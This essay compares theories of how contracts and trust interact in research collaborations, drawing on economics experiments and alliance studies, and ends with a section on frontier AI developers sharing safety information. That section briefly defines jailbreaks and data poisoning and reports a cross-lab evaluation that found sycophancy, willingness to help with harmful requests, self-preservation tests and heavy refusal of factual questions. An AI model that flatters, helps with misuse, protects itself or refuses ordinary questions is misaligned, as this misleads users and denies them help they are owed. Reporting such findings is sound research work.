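Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2001) found crowding out in a more commercial setting. According to Gilson and colleagues' summary, people who had only trust to rely on often paid more and worked harder than self-interest required. When the contract also allowed a third party to fine someone who failed to perform, average price and effort fell significantly, shirking increased, and trust almost vanished.

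Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2024) later examined the effect across eight experiments in *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation*. They found that incentive contracts could reduce voluntary cooperation even after the incentives had ended. This also happened when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly, although repetition otherwise raised effort a great deal. A continuing relationship therefore does not always prevent crowding out.

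However, Gächter and colleagues traced most of the decline to lower wage offers from employers who could use incentives. Workers still repaid generous wages with extra effort, much as they did without incentives. In a collaboration, the greater danger may therefore be that the firm that can threaten to sue becomes less generous. For example, a large drug company that could sue over poor results might see less reason to lend its partner its best chemists.

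### When partial enforcement does the most harm

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, tested whether behaviour always improves as enforcement becomes more likely. They had 154 participants at Berkeley and Harvard play a contract game for money. In effect, a buyer decided whether to enter a contract, and a seller then decided whether to honour it or cheat. If the seller cheated, a random draw determined whether a court held the seller liable.

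| What happened | Buyer received | Seller received |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Seller performed | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Seller cheated and the court held the seller liable | $1.50 | $1.20 |
| Seller cheated and escaped liability | $0.20 | $2.50 |

With a 90 percent chance of liability, cheating earns the seller $1.33 on average, so even a selfish seller does better by performing. With a 10 percent chance, cheating earns $2.37 on average. The buyer can then expect only 33 cents from dealing with a cheat, less than the 50 cents from staying out, and so has to judge whether the seller is honest.

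Bohnet and colleagues predicted that honesty would decline when the chance of liability is intermediate, which with these payoffs means between 23 and 77 percent. At 50 percent, a seller can expect $1.85 from cheating, more than from being honest. A buyer can expect 85 cents even from a seller who is certain to cheat, because the court so often makes up the loss, and so has no reason to avoid cheats. Honest sellers would therefore get no more business than cheats and would earn less from it.

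In five of the six sessions, participants met a new partner each round. Over the first three rounds, sellers performed 86 percent of contracts when the chance of liability was 90 percent, 51 percent when it was 10 percent, and 32 percent when it was 50 percent. All the groups then played six more rounds with a 10 percent chance of liability. Sellers performed 41 percent of contracts in the first of these rounds and 77 percent in the last. Of the 69 sellers, 33 switched from cheating to performing, and none switched back.

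These figures cover only the contracts that buyers chose to enter. In the last round, buyers turned down about half of the possible deals, and sellers performed on only 38 percent of all possible deals. Weak enforcement made the remaining sellers more honest, but it also prevented many profitable deals.

The harm from partial enforcement also depends on the damages. The court in this game awarded expectation damages, which gave the buyer the full $1.50. If it had instead restored the buyer to the 50 cents available without a contract, much as reliance damages would, a buyer could never gain by dealing with a known cheat and would have to choose sellers carefully however likely enforcement was. Bohnet and colleagues did not test this version, but the reasoning supports Gilson and colleagues' preference for reliance damages. However, a selfish seller would always cheat under this rule, because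 even one who had to pay damages would keep $2.20. Reliance damages therefore work best when firms can find out what their partners are like, which is the purpose of the reports and meetings in a braided contract.

The remaining session is the most relevant to business partners, because its 16 participants kept the same partner throughout. In the first three rounds they faced the same 50 percent chance of liability that had badly damaged trust among strangers, yet sellers performed 22 of 23 contracts. Cooperation stayed fairly high until the last round, when every buyer refused to deal. One session is weak evidence, but it suggests that a continuing relationship can protect trust from partial enforcement until the relationship is about to end. The options in the drug contracts were meant to address that final stage.

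### When law and trust support each other

Gilson and colleagues also cite two experiments with contrary results. Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger (2004), in *Order with Some Law*, found that low-cost contracts helped people cooperate when they were unlikely to deal with each other again. Mary Rigdon (2009) found no evidence that trusting a worker was more efficient than using rewards or penalties. The first result fits the collapse in Bohnet and colleagues' last round, since a contract is most useful when people have no future business to lose.

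Courts may also help partners punish the right behaviour. Baker and Choi's *Crowding In* models a long relationship in which lawsuits cost money and a party that refuses to trade after a suspected breach may give up a profitable relationship by mistake. A court's judgment can make that mistake less likely. Suppose a drug search fails and the company that paid for it suspects its partner of neglect. The company can carry on with the relationship if a court finds that the partner used its best efforts, or leave with more confidence if the court finds neglect.

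Baker and Choi conclude that the best arrangement will often combine modest legal penalties with informal ones. Low penalties keep down the cost of litigation, and an occasional lawsuit still produces useful information. This resembles a braided contract, but Baker and Choi seriously disagree with Gilson and colleagues about what courts should examine. Baker and Choi think the most useful rulings are those on vague standards such as "best efforts" and "good faith". Gilson and colleagues don't want courts to assess how hard a partner tried, because they doubt that a judge can tell. If the judge is often wrong, the ruling could lead a firm to abandon an honest partner.

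#### Enforcing the price but not the quality

The experiment in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) was closer in structure to a braided contract. It placed 629 people, mainly students in Zurich, in markets of seven buyers and ten sellers. Buyers offered a price and asked for a level of quality from 1 to 9, which nobody could ever enforce.

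Higher quality cost the seller more and raised the chance of a good result, from 10 percent at the lowest level to 90 percent at the highest. Buyers saw only the result, so they could not be sure whether a bad one came from low quality or bad luck. Before trading began, the experimenters influenced how much buyers trusted sellers by showing some buyers a past session in which sellers had repaid high prices with high quality, and others a session in which sellers had mostly not done so.

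When the buyer's promised price was not binding and partners were anonymous, buyers paid what they had promised in only 13 percent of deals in the trusting markets and 11 percent in the distrustful ones. Sellers soon stopped believing the promises. The buyers' initial trust made almost no difference to average quality, which was 2.6 in the trusting markets and 2.5 in the distrustful ones.

Once the price was legally binding, sellers inclined to return a favour could see that a generous offer was real, and they gave trusting buyers better quality. But other sellers took the high price and did the minimum, so generous offers did not pay on average and buyers gradually stopped making them.

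The gains from trust were large and lasted at least until the final rounds only when buyers could also recognise sellers from one round to the next. Trusting buyers offered high prices to sellers with good records and avoided those with bad ones. Distrustful buyers offered low prices from the start, so they never learned which sellers would have reciprocated a higher price.

Enforcing the price made voluntary quality more likely, which is good evidence against the broadest form of the objection, that enforcing any part of a bargain undermines the rest. The arrangement resembles Bristol-Myers's enforceable duty to fund research whose success nobody could guarantee. But the further improvement came from information, not from another legal sanction. The experimenters supplied that information accurately and automatically, whereas a partner in a real collaboration writes its own reports and may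 slant them.

Bartling and colleagues' results also qualify the claim that a contract can produce trust. Distrustful buyers gained little from binding prices or the chance to track their sellers, because they never took the first risk. Two firms that expect little of each other may likewise share only what the contract requires, and find nothing in the reports to change their minds. In another set of distrustful markets, the experimenters let every buyer see every seller's results, and found that enforcement this strong could substitute for trust. Research partners rarely have so much information, since each sees mainly its own collaborations.

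The effect of a sanction may also depend on who chooses it. *Trust and the Law*, a 2022 review of the evidence, concludes that rules imposed by an experimenter or by one participant tend to weaken trust, while rules that a group adopts by referendum tend to strengthen cooperation. A braided contract is closer to a rule that people choose, since both firms sign it. But a small company that urgently needs money may feel that its partner imposed the terms.

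### The danger of asking for help

Gilson and colleagues accept that law can crowd out trust, but argue that it does so by making it harder for partners to judge each other's motives. If heavy damages apply to every term of a contract, a firm may behave well only because it fears a lawsuit. A firm that insists on large penalties may also seem unlikely to return a favour. Its partner will then want everything in writing, and neither will learn how the other behaves when it has a choice.

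Heavy sanctions also discourage behavior that builds trust. Gilson and colleagues blame the "breacher-status" rule. When a contract breaks down, the law treats only one party as the breacher, who must pay damages and can also lose valuable rights already earned. The parties cannot easily soften the rule by agreeing on very low damages, because a court might refuse to enforce them.

This makes even admitting a problem risky, since the partner may treat the admission as a breach. The partner also has no duty to help limit losses until a breach occurs, so it can ignore a reasonable request for a change. Gilson and colleagues compare the power to declare a breach to a nuclear first strike, because the party that uses it can keep all the gains and leave the other with all the losses.

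In a hypothetical example, a supplier realises that a design change would save it and its customer $2 million, split equally. There is a 90 percent chance that the customer will agree to the change and a 10 percent chance that it will use the request to declare a breach, which would cost the supplier $12 million in damages and lost payments. Asking would cost the supplier $300,000 on average (0.9 × $1 million − 0.1 × $12 million), so it says nothing. The firms lose the saving, and the supplier loses a chance to learn that its customer is reasonable.

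If the customer could not declare a breach, the supplier would gain $900,000 on average by asking. A braided contract aims to make asking similarly worthwhile during the research, because a scientist who reports a failed experiment or asks to change the plan is doing what the contract requires. Courts punish only blatant cheating, which an honest firm can easily avoid, so the firm's partner can still treat its openness and flexibility as signs of good intentions.

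Braided contracts protect candour about the research better than candour about breaches of the process duties. Suppose an engineer discovers that a colleague has mistakenly used the partner's confidential data in another project. Admitting it would be trustworthy, but it might also give the partner grounds to end a valuable licence, as Emisphere did with Lilly. A period for correcting breaches, like the 60 days in the Pharmacopeia agreement, makes it safer to admit a late report. It helps less with a leak, because a rival will still know what it has learned.

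### How well the experiments test this answer

In most of these experiments, people faced sanctions for failing to deliver what they had promised. The results support Gilson and colleagues' warning about enforcing outcomes, but cannot show that sanctions for withholding information are harmless.

The day-care fine is an awkward case for the theory. Gilson and colleagues use it as an example of crowding out, yet it had several features of a low-powered sanction. It was small, it applied to a clear rule, and a teacher could prove a breach by looking at a clock. Gilson and colleagues could reply that occasional lateness is an ordinary lapse, unlike secretly giving a partner's data to a competitor. That distinction is fair, but it means limiting sanctions to provable failures is not enough. The failures probably also need to be serious.

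Two other studies that Gilson and colleagues cite raise doubts about their explanation. Daniel Houser and colleagues (2008) found that threats of sanctions often failed to produce cooperation, and attributed this to the incentives themselves rather than to what people inferred about each other's intentions. If so, a sanction could weaken cooperation even when people infer nothing bad about the partner who proposed it. Eileen Chou and colleagues (2010) found in small experiments with students that negotiating and having a contract harmed relationships, cooperation and team performance. Gilson and colleagues object that this study does not explain why the harm occurred. That limits what a lawyer can learn from it, but the result is still evidence against the idea that only heavy sanctions do damage.

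Companies may also react differently from students and parents, because they deal with lawyers all the time and are less likely to see a contract clause as an insult. *Scaffolding* (Hadfield and Bozovic, 2012) found that innovative firms make heavy use of formal contracts while still relying on informal enforcement, which would be strange if contracts usually destroyed trust. But firms that expect a contract to damage a relationship may avoid writing one, so the partnerships that do have contracts may be the ones that tolerate them best.

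A small change to Bartling and colleagues' design would test the theory more directly. Sellers would know how a project was going and would choose whether to tell the buyer. A court could fine sellers for withholding this information in one group, for poor results in a second, and not at all in a third. If Gilson and colleagues are right, fines for poor results should make sellers less open and reduce the effort they volunteer, while fines for withholding information should not. If effort fell in both groups with fines, limiting courts to enforcing the process duties would not be enough to protect trust.

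## How far real collaborations follow the model

A few hand-picked contracts can show that the braided form exists, but not how many collaborations use it or why. Researchers have since interviewed executives and coded several hundred alliance agreements. Their evidence broadly supports the view that firms that invent things together write long contracts and seldom sue. The evidence is weaker that the committees and reports exist mainly to build trust, because other explanations predict much the same contracts.

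### What executives said about their contracts

Hadfield and Bozovic followed Macaulay's method and interviewed 30 businesses in California. They found some by cold-calling companies from a business database and others through personal contacts. Each interview lasted between 45 minutes and two and a half hours, nearly always with a senior executive. Hadfield and Bozovic had planned to ask everyone about an outside relationship that mattered for innovation, but many of the randomly chosen firms did not consider themselves innovative. They asked those firms about an important customer or supplier instead, and recruited more companies they expected to be innovative. The final sample included 18 innovative firms, which had between 10 and 75,000 employees, and 12 others, all small.

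The 12 other firms behaved much like Macaulay's. A clothing manufacturer's order forms, for example, gave customers no right to cancel. In practice, the company let them cancel early in production, and if they cancelled later, it asked them to take the half-finished clothes at a discount.

The innovative firms worked with their lawyers to write detailed contracts, amended the contracts as the work changed and consulted them when something went wrong, but did not expect to sue. An executive at a consumer electronics company cited contracts to partners "all the time", but said that neither side intended to use them in court. Another, at a processor manufacturer, had never seen a contract reach court, even when a project had gone terribly wrong. Executives said that courts were too slow for their business and that legal fees would probably exceed any award. They also doubted that a court could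 value jointly developed technology.

The collaborations broadly followed the theory of braided contracts, but the executives were more guarded with their partners than it suggests. As a project went on, each firm learned things about its own costs and prospects that the other did not know. Firms often kept this information to themselves, even when sharing it would have led to better decisions, partly because neither could be sure that the relationship would last. Executives who reread the contract to check their company's obligations usually did not tell the partner. A braided contract is supposed to reduce the need for such caution. Hadfield and Bozovic did not collect the contracts, so the guarded firms may have been those whose contracts required little reporting.

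The executives also relied on reputation more than Gilson and colleagues would expect. Many said that their industries were small, that everyone knew everyone else, and that engineers who changed employers spread news of how a company had behaved. Gilson and colleagues doubt that outsiders can tell cheating from bad luck when a project fails. Both views could be right, because a former employee can report that a company misused a partner's designs, but outsiders would still struggle to judge whether its engineers had tried hard enough.

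Company size might explain part of the difference between the groups, because all the firms in the comparison group were small. Size can't explain all of it, since even an advertising agency with ten employees kept a formal record of each change to its contracts.

### Contract language as a shared test of breach

Hadfield and Bozovic wanted to explain why companies pay lawyers to write contracts they do not expect to enforce. They propose that a contract gives both firms a common way to decide whether one of them has broken its promise, which they call "scaffolding".

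Firms still punish a breach informally, for example by ending the relationship. But this works well only if both firms agree on what deserves punishment. A firm that believes it kept its promise will see the punishment as an attack.

Makers of ordinary goods can rely on the customs of their trade. A manufacturer of shopping bags said that a customer who orders the wrong bags has to accept them. In the clothing trade, the manufacturer bears the loss if it failed to double-check the mistaken order. Firms inventing something have no such customs, so they use contract law. Each firm can ask its own lawyers whether an action was a breach, and the lawyers will often agree because they learned the same rules for interpreting vague terms.

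Legal questions also always have an answer. If a supplier's device is twice as fast as agreed but uses three times as much power, engineers might have no settled view on whether the supplier has kept its promise. A court would have to decide, and lawyers can try to predict its decision.

A hypothetical example shows how much a common test could help. Suppose two firms judge doubtful acts by their own sense of fairness, and each independently calls half of them breaches. They will disagree about half of the acts. If each firm instead asks a lawyer who has a 90 percent chance of giving the answer a court would give, and the lawyers' errors are independent, the firms will disagree only 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

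Scaffolding depends less on courts than braiding does. In a braided contract, the firms share information partly because a court could penalise them for refusing, and what they learn makes informal enforcement possible. Scaffolding can work even if neither firm would ever sue, and it can cover the whole contract, including promises of "best efforts" that a court would find hard to assess.

Some of the interviews support the scaffolding account. One executive accepted that no court would enforce memoranda of understanding, but valued them because they made clear what the two sides had agreed. The threat of a penalty for withholding information cannot explain why the executive valued them. But an executive at an equipment supplier thought that the possibility of a lawsuit helped, even though nobody wanted one. Lawyers also need some firms to go to court, because they predict the outcome of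 new disputes partly from earlier rulings. Hadfield and Bozovic see their account as complementing braiding, and nothing in the interviews rules out a contract that works in both ways.

### Leaks and poor coordination

Matthew Jennejohn, a law professor and one of the main critics of Gilson and colleagues, analysed a broad range of alliance agreements in *The Private Order of Innovation Networks* (2015). He reported that many lacked braiding mechanisms in situations where the theory predicts them. This casts doubt on the idea that firms need committees and required reports before they can trust each other.

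Jennejohn argues that Gilson and colleagues consider only one danger, opportunism by a partner. Firms also worry about "spillovers", where valuable technology leaks to other companies, and "entropy", where teams doing connected work get out of step. Each danger is more serious in some alliances than in others, so their contracts differ. Sharing information helps a firm judge its partner's honesty, but it does not prevent leaks and may make them more likely.

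A spillover can happen without cheating. Under American patent law, each joint owner of an invention may license it without the other's consent and without sharing the proceeds, unless they have agreed otherwise. An honest firm could therefore license a jointly owned drug to its partner's main competitor. A veto would protect the partner against this, but trust offers little protection because the firm is entitled to grant the license.

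Jennejohn's *Braided Agreements and New Frontiers for Relational Contract Theory* (2020) identifies three uses for a veto on a joint committee. A firm can steer the research away from areas that overlap with its own patents or its other alliances. It can block a decision about whether an invention belongs to one firm or to both. If both own the invention, it can stop its partner from licensing it to others. In all three cases, unanimity matters because it lets a firm block an action, regardless of what the committee members learn about each other.

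A 2004 agreement between Genelabs and Gilead supports this reading. It set up a separate patent committee, which also had to decide unanimously and which continued after the research ended. By then the firms still had patents to manage but no more experiments to plan or interpret together, so a need to build trust in the laboratory does not explain the committee well.

Entropy explains other contract features, such as joint committees. When several suppliers design connected parts at the same time, as they did for the Boeing 787, each can do honest and competent work and still produce parts that don't fit together. A joint committee can track who is doing what, and a group of specialised committees can divide up the problems. In a 2011 drug agreement, Janssen and Pharmacyclics created committees for different kinds of problem and agreed to send unresolved disputes to one of two private procedures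 or to a federal court, depending on the subject.

In *The New Institutionalism in Contract Scholarship*, a review for the legal website Jotwell, Scott (2017) accepted much of the criticism. Scott, one of the three scholars behind the theory of braiding, restated the case for it but agreed that spillovers and entropy "add importantly" to understanding how alliances work. The review described Jennejohn's account as richer, more complex and "thus less clean", and the empirical results as preliminary. Scott did not offer another explanation for the alliances that lacked braiding mechanisms.

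The loss of simplicity makes the explanation harder to test. If firms respond to three dangers in varying proportions, a researcher can explain almost any contract afterwards by supposing that one danger was unusually serious. The explanation is testable only if someone measures the dangers separately from the contracts.

In a 2014 article that Jennejohn summarises, Gilson and colleagues also argued that firms' choice of braiding over other kinds of contract depends on how uncertain the deals in a market are and how many similar deals there are. When uncertainty is low, firms write precise rules. When it is high but similar deals are common, as in company takeovers, firms use broad standards, because courts get practice in applying them. Firms use braiding when uncertainty is high and each deal is unusual. This may explain why biotechnology contracts differ from cotton contracts but, as Jennejohn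 points out, not why two biotechnology contracts differ from each other.

### What 653 drug agreements add

*Do Networks Govern Contracts?* (Jennejohn 2022) tested the idea about leaks on a larger scale. Jennejohn's team mapped more than 30,000 contracts between drug and biotechnology companies from 1995 to 2015. They then drew a random sample of collaborations and coded the terms of 653 agreements by hand, including whether each had a general steering committee and whether it had a separate committee for patents.

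The study addressed an older theory that reputation makes formal contracts less necessary. David Robinson and Toby Stuart argued in 2007 that past alliances between biotechnology firms form a network that helps to govern new ones. If a firm cheats one partner, others may hear about it. On this view, firms with many connections should need less formal protection.

Jennejohn reasoned that technology can also leak to competitors through the same connections. Pfizer had 2,630 links to other companies in the network, while most companies had one or two. Pfizer therefore had many opportunities to pass on discoveries that a small company shared with it. If leaks are the main worry, better-connected firms should use more committees, and Jennejohn found that they did.

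Jennejohn illustrates the danger with iBio, a small company that spent ten years developing vaccines with the research organisation Fraunhofer. Fraunhofer later used technology from their joint work in a project with one of iBio's competitors. iBio sued in Delaware, arguing that Fraunhofer had broken their licence terms, rather than relying on its ability to damage Fraunhofer's reputation.

Jennejohn also interviewed lawyers, executives and alliance managers, and some of their answers directly challenge the theory of braiding. One interviewee thought opportunism was a serious problem only in rare cases, usually involving an eccentric founder of a small company. Another said hold-up was seldom acute because firms invested fairly modest sums. An alliance manager reported that the disputes that reached chief executives were typically about who owned intellectual property or related regulatory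 concerns.

Other interviews support Gilson and colleagues. Two interviewees said committee members worked hard to agree because they did not want to take problems to their superiors, which is how the contract referee mechanism is meant to work. One of them, a law firm partner, also said the steering committee gave early warning that the science was failing. The partner said a committee was useful even if one firm owned all the results, because it let the firms see what was happening, but was particularly important if they owned the results jointly. Committees therefore seem to serve both purposes, and a single meeting could easily do so.

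The map supports another part of the theory. Only about 22 percent of the deals were repeats between the same two partners, so most firms could not rely on the prospect of another contract to keep a partner honest. Gilson and colleagues think this situation calls for braiding.

Jennejohn's result does not necessarily contradict Robinson and Stuart's. Robinson and Stuart looked at whether one firm bought shares in the other and how much funding it pledged, but did not analyse the contracts' detailed terms. A company may feel no need to own part of a partner with a good reputation but still want a veto over what that partner does with a joint patent. Reputation could therefore replace one kind of formal protection while the same network of alliances increases the need for another.

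Most of the agreements in the sample came from filings by publicly traded companies, so successful firms are probably overrepresented. The companies had also often blacked out sensitive terms. Jennejohn warns that the correlation alone does not show that connections cause firms to use committees, and relies on the interviews to support the causal claim. The 2022 article leaves a direct comparison with braiding to later research.

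### Reputation among manufacturers

Networks may matter more in manufacturing. In *Beyond Relational Contracts*, Bernstein (2016) studied the master agreements between large manufacturers in the American Midwest and their suppliers, and concluded that most of the terms let the companies govern themselves, much as people inside a single firm do, and were not designed to create legal obligations. Connections among the companies strengthened this arrangement by making misconduct more damaging to a supplier's reputation.

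Deere's agreement with Stanadyne, which includes supplier ratings but no general duty to buy, fits Bernstein's account as well as it fits braiding. Gilson and colleagues emphasise what the two companies learned about each other, while Bernstein gives more weight to what other companies could learn about them. We cannot tell from the contract alone which mattered more to Stanadyne. Suppliers with few other customers in the region had less reputation to lose there, so it would help to know whether they behaved worse than suppliers with many.

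### Joint negotiation of a missile contract

In the 2020 article, Jennejohn also looked for braiding in American defence procurement. When the Department of Defense buys a new weapon, it normally writes a statement of the work it wants and invites proposals. Suppliers prepare these largely on their own, and the department checks them before negotiating with a finalist. In "alpha contracting", the department chooses one supplier at the start and gives it only broad objectives. The two sides then jointly write the statement of work, the request for proposals and the proposal.

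The Navy and the Air Force used this method for the Joint Standoff Weapon, which aircraft could launch from beyond the reach of enemy defences. Early estimates put its cost at several times the target. The government and the contractor worked from a chart that separated fixed requirements, such as the annual number of missiles, from those they could change together. Once they had agreed on a draft request for proposals, any change needed the approval of a joint board with five main members from each side. Another joint board dealt with costs. A panel of senior officers and executives supervised both boards and took up the issues they referred to it.

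In a 1997 case study of the programme, Mark Nissen concluded that this process appeared to build trust, which carried over into the work itself. Jennejohn treats this as support for braiding, particularly because the government often uses alpha contracting with suppliers it has known for years. The two sides built a formal structure even though they could have relied on the supplier's wish for future business.

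The Navy had once relied much more on personal assurances. During the Civil War, it orally awarded the contract for the ironclad warship *Monitor* after the designer promised to build it in 100 days for $275,000. The Navy then demanded a full refund if the ship failed. The builders, who had already hired subcontractors, apparently accepted this term because a naval official assured them that the Navy did not intend them to suffer.

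The missile programme is good evidence that formal procedures and trust can grow together, but weaker evidence that people adopt the procedures to create trust. Gilson and colleagues developed their theory for partners who do not yet know each other well, whereas alpha contracting often involves partners who do. The programme's managers also borrowed the joint board from engineering, where such boards stop a change to one part of a missile from causing problems in another. The board was therefore a solution to entropy, and the trust it created was a by-product.

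Jennejohn describes how the boards worked but does not identify a duty that either side could have enforced in court if the other had stopped cooperating. If no such duty existed, the process had committees like those in a braided contract but lacked the legal enforcement.

### Termination rights and ownership

A simpler explanation is that the company paying for research keeps control by being able to end it. In *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, Lerner and Malmendier (2008) considered the risk that researchers will spend a funder's money on their other projects. They argued that if the contract cannot specify the research, the funder should have an option to terminate it and receive broad rights to the results. The threat of termination discourages researchers from diverting the money. If using the option is costly, the funder will not use it without good reason. Lerner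 and Malmendier found that biotechnology agreements were more likely to include such options when the research was hard to specify.

Bristol-Myers Squibb's right to leave after a deadlock and keep its licences was a similar option. This finding is compatible with braiding, because Gilson and colleagues also expect easy exit from uncertain projects, and a funder needs information from the laboratory to know when to leave. Lerner and Malmendier argue that the threat of losing the project is mainly what keeps the researchers honest, while Gilson and colleagues add the threat that both firms will lose what they have learned about each other.

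In *Contract, Uncertainty and Innovation*, Gilson and colleagues describe a "fundamental shift from vertical integration to contract" in cutting-edge innovation. Lee argues in *Innovation and the Firm* that vertical integration is instead resurgent in fields that depend heavily on patents, including drugs, agricultural biotechnology and information technology. Companies increasingly buy the firms that supply their technology instead of only licensing the patents.

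Lee's main explanation is that much technical knowledge is tacit, meaning that skilled people have it but patents do not disclose it. A buyer may also want a team that can keep inventing, or may need to grow quickly. Buyers often buy a whole organisation and leave it considerable freedom, which Lee calls "semi-integration".

If Lee is right, Gilson and colleagues have overstated how far contracts have replaced ownership, but braided contracts could still work as they describe where firms do use them. Jennejohn notes that large drug companies sometimes use an alliance as a first step towards buying their partner. The reports and laboratory visits would then help the larger company decide whether to buy. A partner that had become hard to replace would be an attractive purchase, whereas Gilson and colleagues expect the same dependence to keep two independent firms cooperating.

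### Telling the explanations apart

Long contracts, rare lawsuits and a reluctance to involve senior managers fit nearly all of these accounts. Evidence about where firms use committees and detailed terms is more useful for telling them apart, because each predicts a different pattern.

| Main purpose of the formal terms | Where they should be most common | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building trust (braiding) | Uncertain projects between partners who do not know each other well | Mixed: most drug partners had no earlier deal together, but many uncertain alliances lacked the terms and some long-standing defence partners used them |
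| Giving a common test of breach (scaffolding) | New kinds of work that have no trade customs | Supportive, from 30 interviews without the contracts |
| Preventing leaks | Joint ownership of results, or partners with many other alliances | Supportive, from 653 drug agreements and interviews |
| Coordinating the work | Projects whose parts depend closely on each other | Supportive, but mainly from individual examples |

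Repeat deals would better test whether committees mainly build trust or mainly prevent leaks. If they mainly build trust, two firms that have already worked together should often write a simpler second contract. If they mainly prevent leaks, the firms should keep them for as long as they jointly own inventions. Jennejohn's map probably contains about 7,000 repeat deals (22 percent of 32,000), although many of those contracts are not public.

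Researchers could also compare similar alliances between new partners, some of which give all the results to one firm while others divide them. Braiding predicts committees in both groups. If firms instead set up committees because they worry about leaks, there should be far fewer where one firm owns everything. Researchers could then check which projects met their goals, since a common contract term may still do little to help firms invent anything.

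## What frontier AI developers have agreed to share and review

Publicly traded drug companies file many of their collaboration agreements with a regulator, so researchers can study the clauses, but frontier AI developers have disclosed much less about how they cooperate on safety. As of December 2026, the main arrangements are a signed agreement to share information, a 2025 exercise in which two rivals tested each other's models, a plan for a standards body that grew out of private talks, and a voluntary accord with the White House. None is known to let one developer sue another for withholding safety information.

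### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft launched the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on the safety and security of advanced AI. By June 2026 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the list its executive director, Meserole (2026), gave a congressional subcommittee. Elon Musk's xAI was not a member.

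All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
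- Threats are possible attempts to break into models or manipulate them. Members can share the names of likely attackers, their methods and the technical signs of an attack.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting with a high degree of autonomy.

Only members receive the information, and the Forum describes the scope as narrow. The three categories mainly cover dangers, so they clearly include a new jailbreak but do not obviously include a training method that makes models resist jailbreaks. In practice, members seem to have gone a little further. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that they had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and also "enhanced safety protocols". The three formal categories had not changed by May 2026, judging by the Forum's *FMF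 Information Sharing* page.

The members' obligations to one another are less clear. The Forum spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers defining the scope of "voluntary inter-firm information-sharing" and establishing "necessary legal protections". The Forum applies "voluntary" to the sharing itself rather than to the decision to sign, which suggests that a member can keep a discovery to itself without breaching the agreement.

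On that reading, the legal protections apply once a member has shared something, perhaps by stopping the other members from passing it on or using it to build products. Similarly, Deere's agreement with Stanadyne did not require Deere to order any parts but bound it to each order it placed. The full text of the Forum's agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether this reading is right. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* also could not tell how anyone would enforce the agreement, "if at all".

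Even a firm duty to share would be hard to enforce without a right to inspect records. Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models, and fixes its own model without telling them. The rivals may never find out that it knew unless someone outside the company can read its internal records. Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb had to keep detailed records and give each other reasonable access to the data. The Forum's announcement mentions no comparable requirement.

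The Forum also helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on how attackers were using its models. These notifications and the February update are evidence that real information moves between competitors, but the evidence comes from the organisation that runs the exchange and can't show how much the members hold back.

In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for "clearer frameworks and protections" to encourage companies to share. The brief also covers sharing between developers and governments, which it describes as voluntary and sometimes informal, so the call may refer to gaps there rather than in the members' own agreement.

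### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the same developer interfaces as paying customers. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards because they would have blocked some of the tests. In August, both published their results under nearly the same title, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

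Anthropic looked for problems such as flattery, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. It judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions in tests of factual accuracy. Anthropic rated some of its competitor's models at least as highly as its own, so the reviewers were probably fairly candid.

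The published reports describe the access but not any contract behind it, so it is unclear whether either company could have enforced its rival's part of the exchange. Enforcement may not have been necessary, because each could see at once whether the other had granted access, and each held test results that would embarrass the other. If one had backed out or withheld its findings, the other could have stopped cooperating too.

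Neither company revealed much by taking part. The models were already on sale, and the tests did not require either company to share its training data or the numerical weights that make up a model. This limits what we can learn from the exercise about deeper cooperation. A developer that reviewed a rival's unfinished model would learn about its strengths months before the public did, and would have far more to gain by misusing what it saw.

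An incident at about the same time shows how a developer can punish a rival without going to court. Wired's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to its models, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking terms of service that barred customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the commercial dispute did not have to end safety testing. But Anthropic was relying on its own judgment to distinguish permitted testing from competitive use.

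### The talks disclosed in September 2026

A year later the two companies were discussing broader cooperation with Google DeepMind. On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that the three had been working together on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that Lehane compared this to airlines helping one another on safety, and that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust exemption.

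The announcement came three days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for developers to restrain the most advanced systems. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the companies had already been considering a joint standards body when the essay appeared.

Talks alone create few legal duties. A company can generally leave a negotiation for any reason unless it has promised to negotiate in good faith, as SIGA had promised PharmAthene. No such promise between the three AI developers is public, nor is any list of what they agreed to tell each other during their talks. They may well have signed confidentiality agreements, as Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers did two years before their deal, but that is a guess.

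### The planned standards body

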